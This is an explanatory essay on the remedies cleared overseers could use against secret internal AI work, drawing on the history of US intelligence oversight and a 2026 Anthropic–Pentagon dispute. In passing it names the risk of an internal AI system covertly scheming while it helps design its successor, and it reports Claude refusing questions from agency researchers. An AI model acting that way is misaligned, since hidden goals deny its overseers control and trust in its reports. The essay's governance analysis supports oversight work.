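# What Cleared Overseers of Secret AI Work Can Do When They Find a Serious Problem

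## Secret AI work and the people cleared to inspect it

Internal deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system inside the organisation that built it, whether a company or a government agency, without release to outside users. Outsiders see almost nothing of this use, and one proposal is to let a few people inspect the work in confidence. A cleared overseer is a person or body outside the project that is allowed to see its secrets and obliged to keep them. A remedy is any step the overseer takes after finding a problem, from a private objection to a binding order. The United States has overseen its intelligence agencies in roughly this way since the 1970s, and most knowledge of these remedies comes from there.

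### Why a finding can stay with a few people

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that develop them, mostly for economic reasons. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a system that can do part of their job is worth more to the company as a tool for building the next system than as a product to sell. The leading company gains most from this, and it also has a motive to release less, because a product on the market shows rivals what it can do. Stix and colleagues think a growing number of systems will probably serve only their developers, possibly for as long as they are in service. This is a forecast, but using AI to build AI is already routine. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026)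 that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026.

The AI systems used inside a company often differ from the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request and keep for their own research. Internal systems may also read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which outside chatbot users could not make them do. A serious finding might be that a system with these permissions is scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) while it helps to design its successor. Stix and colleagues treat that as one of two main dangers. The other is that a company's leaders use such systems to gain economic or political power without anyone outside being able to detect it.

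When a released product misbehaves, users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors point it out. Internal use produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot determine for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. They describe a circular problem, in which an overseer needs information that only an overseer with legal powers could compel. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. They also find gaps in how AI laws cover internal use.

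Cleared overseers could inspect secret AI work and find problems that the public cannot see. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which companies share safety information about internal systems with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. But only the developer and a few people who have promised silence would then know what the overseers found. Customers would not leave and newspapers would not ask questions, so the only pressure on the developer would come from the overseers.

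### The American model

For almost three decades after Congress founded the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, the Senate oversaw it by informal agreement, through small subcommittees of two existing committees. *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Raiford, 1976) describes how that arrangement ended. Senator Mansfield proposed a joint oversight committee in 1955, but the Senate rejected it by 59 votes to 27. Later, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had run operations against Americans at home, and both houses opened investigations. The Senate's inquiry, led by Frank Church, confirmed that intelligence agencies had tapped telephones, opened mail and worked to disrupt domestic dissident groups. In April 1976 Church called for a committee with "power of authorization and full access to information". The Senate created one on 19 May, by 72 votes to 22.

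The new Senate Select Committee on Intelligence got a version of each of the two things Church had asked for. It gained a right to be "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, and control over the bills that authorise the CIA's spending. It could also disclose secrets over the President's objection, but only if the full Senate agreed. The House has a counterpart committee.

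The model also includes a secret federal court and inspectors general. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the government to get a warrant from the court before it wiretaps for intelligence purposes inside the country (Leopold, 2009). Inspectors general can see classified work and write reports on it, but they work in the same agencies as the people they investigate. Whistleblower Aid (2026), a legal group, describes an "urgent concern" complaint that its client filed with the intelligence community's inspector general in April 2025. On 9 May, according to a *Washington Post* report the lawyers quote, the Director of National Intelligence placed one of her own advisers in that office, and he continued to report to her. This is one side's account of a dispute, but the arrangement it describes would let the head of the agencies put her own staff in the office meant to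 investigate those agencies.

The committees' powers are weakest over covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. The President must normally report each operation to both intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders of both houses and the senior members of the two committees. Even the full committees cannot forbid an operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) records that Senator Howard Baker had a provision written into the 1980 law to make clear that Congress has no power of approval over a particular covert action. Members of Congress can object and, over time, influence the funding.

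Defenders of these restricted briefings say that members can still take their concerns to the President and, if he ignores them, use their power over the budget. Critics reply that members can't do either if they cannot take notes, ask a lawyer or talk to their own committee. Senator Jay Rockefeller faced those restrictions in 2003.

### Rockefeller's letter to Cheney

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect calls and emails inside the United States without going to the surveillance court. The targets were messages with one end believed to be abroad and a participant linked to al-Qaeda. The agency also gathered telephone and email records in bulk. Three weeks later, officials briefed the four senior members of the two intelligence committees. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), a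 memorandum by the senator's own staff and so a friendly source, notes that in October 2002, 13 of the 15 senators and 18 of the 20 House members on the committees still did not know the programme existed. That month the NSA's director told the committees in a public hearing that he wanted a national dialogue about where to draw the line between security and liberty.

Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia, became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003. According to his staff's memorandum, officials briefed him that month and again on 17 July. But in his own statement of December 2005, which AMERICAblog reprinted in *Bush lied during his press conference* (2005), he said he first learned of the programme on 17 July, and his staff told UPI (2005) the same. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand on 17 July. According to the journalist James Risen, whom Adler and colleagues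 cite, administration officials had told Rockefeller that he must write the letter himself. A contributor to the Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter* said this was because he could not tell even a typist about the programme.

In the short letter, Rockefeller made no accusation and no specific request. He told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the security rules left him with an "inability to consult staff or counsel on my own". He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He said he was keeping a copy in a sealed envelope as a record. NBC News reported in *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel* that he later fetched it from the committee's secure offices. Cheney did not reply.

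The letter mentions only staff and lawyers. In his 2005 statement, Rockefeller added that the administration had also forbidden him to tell other senators, including those on his own committee. That rule had a weaker legal basis than he seems to have believed. The programme was intelligence collection, not covert action, and no statute provided for briefing only four members on such programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reported in 2009 on a study by the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts concluded that arguably no law stopped committee leaders from telling their members what they had heard, as some leaders had done.

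Rockefeller said nothing in public for 29 months. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and Bush acknowledged it. On 19 December, Rockefeller released the letter after checking with the NSA's former director that it held no classified information. The administration was citing the briefings as evidence that it had kept Congress involved. *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* (Shrader, 2005) quotes the White House press secretary as saying, "They were briefed and informed." Rockefeller answered that the members had no chance to approve or disapprove. Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican who had once chaired the intelligence committee, told NBC News that members in that position are informed but not consulted.

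Others who had been in the briefings disputed his account. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, told The Washington Times (2005) that he remembered Rockefeller voicing support and could not recall him objecting at any of the many briefings they attended together. He accused Rockefeller of feigning helplessness when he could have sought action in the committee or through legislation. In a later interview, reported in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, Cheney said the senator had written his letter mainly to protect himself and had later needed to ask Cheney's office for a copy. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the sealed envelope.

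Roberts was partly right. If the analysts of 2009 were correct, Rockefeller could have told his committee colleagues without breaking any statute. But legislation would have required a bill about a programme whose existence was secret, and committee action would have required the votes of members who had never heard of it. The administration might also have stopped briefing him if he had disobeyed its rule. His letter protected his record but did not change the programme.

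Eight months after the letter, an official with the power to withhold legal certification did get the programme changed. The Justice Department periodically certified that the programme was legal. In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, re-examined the programme's legal basis and came to doubt one part of it. In March 2004 the acting Attorney General, James Comey, refused to certify that part, and senior officials prepared to resign. Administration officials called the Gang of Eight to an emergency briefing on 10 March. The next day the NSA's director decided to carry on, partly because, according to a draft inspector general's report that Edward Snowden later leaked, the members he had briefed were supportive. On 19 March Bush withdrew authority for the bulk collection of internet records, and in July the surveillance court approved a version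 of that collection under the 1978 Act.

Comey and Rockefeller both had doubts about the same programme. Comey had lawyers who could study it, and the White House wanted his signature. Bush did not withdraw the authority until at least nine days after Comey refused to sign, and the threat of mass resignation probably did as much as the missing signature. Still, Comey's refusal forced the President to choose, while Rockefeller's letter got no answer. The members of Congress at the emergency briefing knew about the programme but had no vote on it, and the NSA's director counted their reaction as a reason to continue.

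The same gap remains in 2026, though information now reaches more senators. On 17 March the surveillance court issued a secret opinion that, according to Wyden (2026), a senator on the intelligence committee, describes serious abuses of a surveillance law that affect Americans' rights. The committee's chairman and vice chairman, one from each party, asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, but it refused. On 3 June, with a vote on renewing the law perhaps days away, Wyden wrote a classified summary, left it in the Senate's secure reading room and urged every colleague to read it. Any senator could then learn of the abuses before voting but could not fully explain that vote to the public.

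### Four remedies, and who runs the work

Besides objecting privately, an overseer can consider four remedies: cutting off money, publishing the finding, referring it to prosecutors, and ordering the work to stop. A referral gives prosecutors evidence of a possible crime, and they decide whether to act. A binding order requires halt power, meaning legal authority to stop all or part of the work, with a penalty for disobedience. The force of each remedy depends on whether the AI work is a government programme or a private company's.

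Congress can use its control of funding to influence secret AI work at a government agency, although this can be slow. The CIA, for example, can start a covert action with money from a reserve fund without asking Congress first, and Congress gets its say when the fund needs refilling. A company that pays for its AI systems out of sales and investment does not need an appropriation, so a committee could threaten only its government contracts, if it has any.

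The obstacles to publishing a finding depend on who owns the secret. The executive branch classifies government programmes, so an overseer who wants to reveal a finding about one must contend with the President. A company's secrets are commercial unless the government has classified the work. For commercial secrets, a contract or the law that granted access binds the overseer to silence, and either could allow disclosure in an emergency if that exception is written in beforehand. Without such a clause, the company can sue or end the overseer's access.

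Prosecutors have a conflict of interest when the government itself is the suspect. The Justice Department would have had to judge the NSA programme even though one of its own lawyers had written the opinion justifying it. A company has no such protection, but prosecutors need an offence to charge, and running a dangerous system on the company's own premises may not be one.

The President can halt an agency's work on his own authority, as Bush did with part of the NSA programme. Congressional overseers have no such power. The surveillance court can refuse only what the government brings to it, and in 2001 the government did not bring it the NSA programme. Inside a company, managers have the power to stop work, and outsiders have it only if a statute or contract gives it to them.

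The two cases may not stay separate. Stix and colleagues say AI companies could merge with government projects or come under partial state control. Congress would then gain some say over the funding. The work would probably also become classified, and an overseer whose contract had allowed them to publish would now need the President's consent.

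## Withholding money

Congress can end a secret government programme by refusing to fund it. Under the Constitution, the Treasury may pay out only what Congress has appropriated by law, so an agency that loses its appropriation has to stop the work or find money elsewhere, and agencies have done both.

### How a secret programme gets its money

Each year the President sends Congress a budget request. For the intelligence agencies, the public learns little more than a total. The fiscal year 2027 request for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and much of the other agencies' work, was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress then normally passes two laws. The intelligence committees draft an authorisation act, which sets out what the agencies may do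 and the most they may spend on it. The appropriations committees draft a separate act, which provides the money and consists mostly of the defence budget.

The amounts for particular programmes are secret, so the committee lists them in a Schedule of Authorizations, which is part of a classified annex to its report. The public act incorporates the Schedule by reference, giving it the same legal status as a published statute. The President and the appropriations committees receive the annex, and any senator may read it under the committee's security rules.

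In the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI*, Robert Litt, then the top lawyer in the intelligence director's office, explains that only the annex's Schedule has the force of law and that the rest counts for no more than any other committee report. Agencies still have reason to comply with the rest, because the committee that wrote it will also write next year's budget. According to another note from the Federation, the annex for fiscal 2015 required the CIA, the NSA and three other agencies to produce plans for joining a shared computing system.

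Section 504 of the National Security Act, which Congress added in December 1985, lets an agency spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorised it. The U.S. Code defines this to mean that Congress has both authorised the money for that activity and appropriated it. The section also forbids agencies to spend any available funds on an activity for which Congress has denied money.

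The rule has two exceptions. The CIA may draw on its reserve fund, the Reserve for Contingencies, once its director has notified the committees. An agency may also move money from the activity Congress chose to one with a higher priority, if the move meets an emergent need or makes the work more effective or efficient, and if a senior official has notified the committees. Neither exception requires the committees' consent, so a member who objects can do little legally until the next budget, unless both houses pass a new bill.

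No intelligence authorisation act became law between December 2004 and October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation*. During that period, a single sentence in each defence appropriations act authorised all intelligence activities. This satisfied section 504, but some observers thought it weakened Congress's ability to oversee the agencies.

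A committee can hold back part of a programme's budget until the agency meets a condition, such as delivering a report. Budget staff call this a fence. It suits an overseer who has serious doubts about a programme but not yet enough evidence to end it, because the agency must respond before it gets the rest of the money.

### Angola, Nicaragua and Total Information Awareness

In July 1975 President Gerald Ford approved secret CIA aid to two factions in Angola's civil war, which were fighting a third that the Soviet Union and Cuba supported. The CIA paid for the operation, about $32 million in all, from its contingency reserve, so Congress did not vote on it at the start. By December the reserve was running out, the administration wanted more money, and the *New York Times* had just reported the operation. On 19 December the Senate voted 54 to 22 to ban further spending on it through the defence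 budget. The House agreed in January by 323 to 99, and Ford signed the bill in February 1976. That ban covered one year's defence money. The Clark Amendment, which Senator Dick Clark of Iowa attached to an arms export law in June 1976, barred military aid to any Angolan group until Congress specifically authorised it.

The ban lasted until Congress repealed it in 1985, and President Ronald Reagan resumed the aid soon afterwards. The cut came late for Angola, since the Soviet-backed faction had nearly won by the time Ford signed. But it did stop the American operation, largely because the CIA needed new money within months. Press reports also mattered because they let the full Senate vote on an operation that only a few members had known about in the summer.

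Congress tried the same remedy on Nicaragua, where the CIA was arming rebels known as the Contras against the left-wing Sandinista government. The limits were named after Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. In December 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 to bar the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The administration said its purpose was to stop arms reaching guerrillas in El Salvador, and kept arming the Contras. A year later Congress capped the year's spending at $24 million. In October 1984, after the CIA had helped to mine Nicaraguan harbours, Congress banned military support for the Contras, direct or indirect, by the CIA, the Defense Department or any other agency or entity involved in intelligence activities.

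The staff of the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy office, kept the Contras supplied anyway. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, organised the effort with money Congress had not approved. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, other governments and wealthy Americans also contributed, and about $3.8 million came from the profits of secret arms sales to Iran. A lawyer for a White House intelligence board advised that the ban did not cover the council's staff. In August 1986, members of the House committee asked North about his role, and he denied it. The scheme collapsed that autumn after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. Criminal prosecutions followed.

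In 1991 Congress added rules to section 504 that closed part of this gap. No part of the government may now spend money, whatever its source, on a covert action without a formal presidential finding. For other intelligence work, an agency may spend money that Congress did not appropriate only if it reports the activity to the committees under agreed procedures, though it does not need their permission. This second rule applies only to an "intelligence agency", which section 504 defines in nearly the same words as the 1984 ban, so a White House lawyer could repeat the old argument about any secret work that is not covert action.

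Total Information Awareness was a research programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. It aimed to search very large collections of records, including private ones, for signs of terrorist planning. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser during much of the Iran-Contra affair, ran the office in charge. After a public outcry, Congress first made the funding conditional. A law of February 2003 would cut off the research money after 90 days unless the administration sent Congress a detailed report on the programme, including its likely effect on privacy, or the President certified that stopping would endanger national security. The Pentagon delivered the report in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In September Congress ended its funding.

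The September law exempted certain data-analysis tools for counterterrorism, which the classified annex described and the intelligence budget funded. In February 2006 Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the programme's most important parts had moved, under new names, to a research office at NSA headquarters. The law's wording allowed for this. Members who had read the annex could judge how much of the programme would survive, but the public had heard only that Congress had shut it down.

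### Cutting off a government AI project

An AI project that an agency ran itself would depend on appropriations, as these programmes did. If a committee learned that an agency was letting an AI system act on classified networks with little human supervision, it could fence the project's computing budget until an inspector general confirmed that people were checking the system's actions, or it could enter zero for the project in the Schedule. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, so a committee that discovered the problem in November might have to wait most of a year for the next budget. Acting sooner would take a new law, which requires majorities in both houses and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A private warning about next year's money would be quicker and might be enough.

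The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would give the committees earlier notice. The version that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in August 2026 would require the Director of National Intelligence to describe any novel use of AI before the agencies deployed it. The director would also have to issue policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

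Cutting off money is less effective at stopping software than at stopping a guerrilla war. The CIA's Angolan allies needed a steady supply of weapons, but a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that usually costs far less to run than to train. An agency that already owned the computers could keep running a model through a gap in funding, or copy it to an office with a different budget, much as the Total Information Awareness tools moved to the NSA. A ban would work better if it named the activity, so that it covered every copy of the model under any programme name.

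Outside money could also weaken the committees' power to withhold funds. In March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly offered to supply the company's models to the Defense Department "at nominal cost" to ease its move to other suppliers (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the Trump administration's other name for the department). If a developer supplied a secret project on similar terms, the company would bear most of the cost, and the committees would have little to cut.

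### The 2026 cut-off of Anthropic

For a private developer, the equivalent of a budget cut is for the government to stop buying from it. The Trump administration did this to Anthropic in 2026. Its complaint was that Anthropic wanted more limits on the use of its AI than the government would accept, whereas a safety overseer would probably complain of too few limits.

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, traces a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American AI companies each signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. During later negotiations Anthropic asked to bar the department from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing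 up to six months for those that relied on it, such as the Defense Department. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The department based the designation on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system, but the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) refers to "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the two wordings, and the difference decided much of what followed. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before a federal judge in California and the FASCSA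 designation before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

The California judge suspended the section 3252 designation and Trump's directive on 26 March. On 27 August the same judge permanently struck down the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and found that the department had broken the law on agency procedure and violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

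The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on FASCSA on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority accepted the department's fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, and held that FASCSA does not require malice. The dissenting judge thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), also a law firm's analysis, notes that the two courts directly disagreed about motive. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against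 Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the government's action to the failed contract talks.

Both rulings stand for now. The Defense Department may remove Anthropic's products from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

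If the ruling survives, a Defense Secretary could probably exclude a developer on the kind of evidence a cleared overseer might find. A model that covertly pursues its own goals looks like a greater danger to military operations than one that openly refuses some requests. But exclusion would protect the government only as a customer, because the developer could still use the model internally to help build the next one.

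### How much the cut-off cost, and who ordered it

The contract was small beside Anthropic's other income. On 12 February the company put its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $14 billion, and by May it was above $47 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog review of the company's share-sale filing, cites Bloomberg for third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The contract was worth at most $200 million. If all of that had come in a single year, it would have been about 1.4% of the February run rate and about 0.3% of the third-quarter one.

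The contract figure leaves out indirect losses. Hegseth's original order would have forced every military contractor to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and some defence contractors did stop using Claude while others waited. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that government actions and attitudes could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. Anthropic also told the courts that the government was doing it irreparable harm. These losses are hard to see in Anthropic's total revenue, since its run rate more than tripled between February and May. The dispute may even have attracted some customers, as Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the cut-off. A developer that sold mainly to the military would have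 had much more to lose.

The government could also find other suppliers. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Having other suppliers helps an overseer who wants the government to drop an unsafe product, because dropping it would not necessarily leave the military without AI. It is little help in changing how a developer behaves, since the developer can find other customers just as easily.

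The President and the Defense Secretary ordered the cut-off, and the intelligence committees did not control it. Congress had passed the statutes that Hegseth used, but those statutes leave the decision to the executive branch. The agencies that buy an AI system may also be the least willing to give it up. If a cleared overseer on a congressional committee found a serious problem inside a company whose models the Pentagon valued, the committee would have to either persuade the Pentagon to act or get the law changed.

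Congress can write purchasing bans itself. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would bar intelligence agencies from using AI systems found to have generated child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images of adults. The agencies would have to remove such a model from their networks unless they could add safeguards or its provider fixed the fault. A similar clause could let agencies buy only from developers that give cleared inspectors access to their internal systems. The clause would need a majority in both houses and usually the President's signature. A company in Anthropic's position could still refuse the inspectors and give up about 0.3% of its revenue.

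## Publishing secret findings over the President's objection

An overseer who cannot cut off funding for a programme can try to tell the public about it. The President controls what the executive branch keeps secret, but each house of Congress has a rule that lets it publish classified information over his objection. The Senate wrote its rule in 1976, soon after a dispute over publishing a secret finding.

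In the autumn of 1975 the Church committee finished a report on CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, and President Ford asked the committee not to publish it. On 20 November the Senate discussed the report in closed session without taking a vote, and the committee released it the same day. Church told the Senate the following spring, in a speech that Raiford reprints, that this was one of the few disputes his committee and the executive had failed to settle by agreement. He wanted a fixed procedure for such cases, with the burden of proof on whoever argued for secrecy and the full Senate making the important decisions. The Senate's Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 for an intelligence committee with no power to publish. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the compromise the Senate adopted in May 1976, restored that power.

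### How section 8 works

Any member of the Intelligence Committee can ask for a vote on publishing information the committee holds. The committee must meet to vote within five days, and a majority must decide that publication would serve the public interest. This vote is enough for most information. The remaining steps apply only if the information is classified and the executive branch both submitted it to the committee and wants it kept secret.

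In that case the committee must notify the Senate's majority and minority leaders of its vote and consult them before it tells the President. The Senate added this step in 2004. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information*, a legal commentary, presumes that the purpose was to let the leaders settle the matter first. Once notified, the President has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in publication. If he misses the deadline, the committee may publish.

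If the President objects, the committee, by majority vote, or the two leaders, acting together, may refer the question to the full Senate. Senators discuss it in closed session, then vote in open session without debate and without revealing the information. They can approve publication of all or part of it, forbid publication, or send the matter back to the committee for a final decision. A committee that had already voted to publish would presumably do so, so sending the matter back could let senators allow publication without voting for it themselves.

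The U.S. Senate's *Nonstatutory Standing Orders Not Embraced in the Rules* gives the committee and the President five days each without specifying session days, so these periods appear to run through weekends and recesses. The resolution's time limits for committees to consider bills expressly exclude days when the Senate is not sitting, and its deadlines for the full Senate count only days in session. The table applies these limits to a month that begins on a Monday and in which the Senate sits every weekday.

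| Step | Time limit in section 8 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A member asks for a committee vote | None | Monday 1 March |
| The committee votes to publish | Five days after the request | Friday 5 March |
| The committee consults the Senate leaders | None | Over the weekend |
| The committee notifies the President | None | Monday 8 March |
| The President objects | Five days after the day of notice | Saturday 13 March |
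| The committee votes to refer the question to the Senate | None | Monday 15 March |
| The chairman reports it to the Senate | The next session day | Tuesday 16 March |
| The Senate goes into closed session | The fourth session day after the report | Monday 22 March |
| The Senate votes in public | By the end of the ninth session day after the report | Monday 29 March |

In this example, four weeks pass between the request and the Senate's vote. Senators may move to reconsider a vote on the same day or the next two session days, so the committee might have to wait until 1 April to publish. If the chairman instead reported the matter on the last day before a five-week summer break, the Senate would not take it up until its fourth day back, unless both leaders agreed to start sooner. But once the time limit starts, opponents cannot block a vote by talking, the way they can with most bills.

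### Where the process can stop

Section 8 requires the committee to consult the Senate leaders but not to get their approval, and it sets no limit on how long the consultation may last. But the majority leader appoints the committee's chairman, who might therefore be reluctant to end the talks.

The process can also stop after the President objects. Neither the committee nor the leaders have to refer the question to the Senate, and if nobody does, the information stays secret. A member could argue that the five-day rule also entitles him to a committee vote on referral, since it applies whenever disclosure needs committee action, but a majority could still vote no. If the leaders make the referral themselves, the chairman does not have to report the matter by the next session day, because that deadline applies only when the committee has voted to refer it.

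The majority party has one more seat on the committee than the minority. The minority can force a vote within days, but it needs at least one majority senator to approve publication. When the majority party also holds the White House, that senator must vote against a President of his or her own party.

### Whether anyone has used it

A 2013 report in the Anchorage Daily News said that the committee had never used section 8. Point of Order says only that the full Senate has apparently never voted under it. The record of closed Senate sessions supports this, because a referral would have required a closed session. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* lists every closed Senate session from 1929 to 2014 with its subject. Those after May 1976 dealt with matters such as treaties, weapons, impeachments and Nicaragua, and the list describes none of them as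 a vote on publishing the committee's secrets.

The nearest thing to an exception came a year after the committee's creation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977) records a 9 to 8 vote on 25 May 1977 to recommend that the Senate publish the total intelligence budget. This closely resembles section 8, since the committee had decided that secret information should become public and had asked the full Senate to agree. But the committee was acting under section 13 of the resolution, which had told it to study that question, so the vote is better called a recommendation than a partial use of section 8. A section 8 referral would have forced the Senate to vote within nine session days. Instead, a later budget report by the committee described the recommendation as still "awaiting consideration by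 the full Senate".

The government first published a total twenty years later, after the Federation of American Scientists sued for it. A 2007 law then required annual publication. The National Coalition for History reported that it passed the Senate by 85 votes to 8 and the House by 371 to 40. Passing a law required both houses and the President's signature, but it created a permanent obligation, whereas section 8 would have released one figure.

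Senator Bob Graham's attempt in 2003 did not reach a vote. Graham had chaired the committee until that January and had helped lead a joint congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Bush administration insisted on keeping secret a section of the inquiry's report about the support the hijackers had received inside the United States. In July Graham asked the committee to publish it. In September the chairman, Pat Roberts, and the vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, refused, saying that publication could harm counterterrorism work. Graham could not demand a vote because section 8 gives that right only to committee members, and he had left the committee. The government released most of the secret section in 2016.

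Some senators did not know that they had this power. Ron Wyden had hinted for two years that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records, and said that secrecy rules stopped him from explaining. After Snowden's leak exposed the programme in 2013, Wyden and his Republican colleague Tom Coburn both told a reporter that they had been unaware of section 8. Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, blamed a habit of deference to the President. Kate Martin, who directed a civil liberties group, thought the rule could still help in negotiations, because the executive would know that the committee might publish. That can work only if the committee's members know about the rule and seem willing to use it.

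The executive branch has also disputed how much authority Congress has over secrets. In 1996 the Justice Department argued that the President must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over national security information, including whether government employees could give it to Congress. Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, replied that the President's authority was "by no means exclusive" (*Disclosure of Classified Information to Congress*, 1998). Point of Order describes the Senate's right to publish as beyond serious dispute. No court has tested that right, but the Constitution would make it hard to prosecute senators for their votes, so a Senate majority could probably publish even if the Justice Department objected.

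The 2026 surveillance court opinion, which the administration refused to publish, would be a natural candidate for publication under section 8. As a committee member, Wyden was entitled to ask for a vote on publishing it.

### The 2014 report on CIA detention

The committee had a strong reason to use section 8 after it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, which included waterboarding and secret prisons. The investigation cost $40 million and produced a report of more than 6,000 pages, which the committee approved in December 2012. The CIA disputed the findings, and a year later the public had seen none of the report.

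The committee chose to ask for declassification. In April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to send the summary and conclusions to President Barack Obama, who had said he wanted them published. The CIA returned the summary in August with heavy deletions, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, spent the autumn negotiating over them. A main point of contention was whether the report could use false names for CIA officers so that readers could follow each person's role. The dispute also led to complaints to the Justice Department that year about both the agency and the committee's staff. The committee published the redacted summary of about 500 pages on 9 December, but the full report remained classified.

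Obama's position largely explains why the committee did not turn to section 8. The rule settles disputes in which a President is willing to certify personally that secrecy matters more than publication, and Obama supported publication in principle. The committee and the CIA disagreed about which words to remove, and negotiation suited that better than a vote of the full Senate. A vote was also risky, because most of the committee's Republicans had opposed the report, and a Senate majority against publication would have barred the committee from releasing it.

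Negotiating left the committee dependent on the agency it had investigated, and the delay nearly kept it from publishing the report. Republicans had won the Senate in November and would take over the committee in January, less than a month after publication. Feinstein might have got a fuller version sooner if the administration had believed she would call a vote under section 8. She could have called one at any point in the talks, since section 8 entitles any member to a committee vote within five days of asking for it.

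### The House rule and the 2018 memos

A House committee under Otis Pike of New York investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975, and a majority of its members, who knew the evidence, voted to publish its report. On 29 January 1976, at the President's urging, the full House overruled the committee, voting 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the President certified that it contained nothing harmful to intelligence work. The journalist Daniel Schorr obtained a copy, and the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, printed much of it in February. The House ethics committee spent months looking for the leaker without success.

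The House created a permanent intelligence committee in 1977 and gave it a rule similar to the Senate's, now clause 11(g) of House Rule X. After the committee votes to publish, the President has five days to object personally in writing. The committee may then refer the question to the House without first consulting party leaders. After a referral, the House must vote to go into closed session and may then debate the committee's recommendation for up to two hours. If the House rejects the recommendation, the question returns to the committee.

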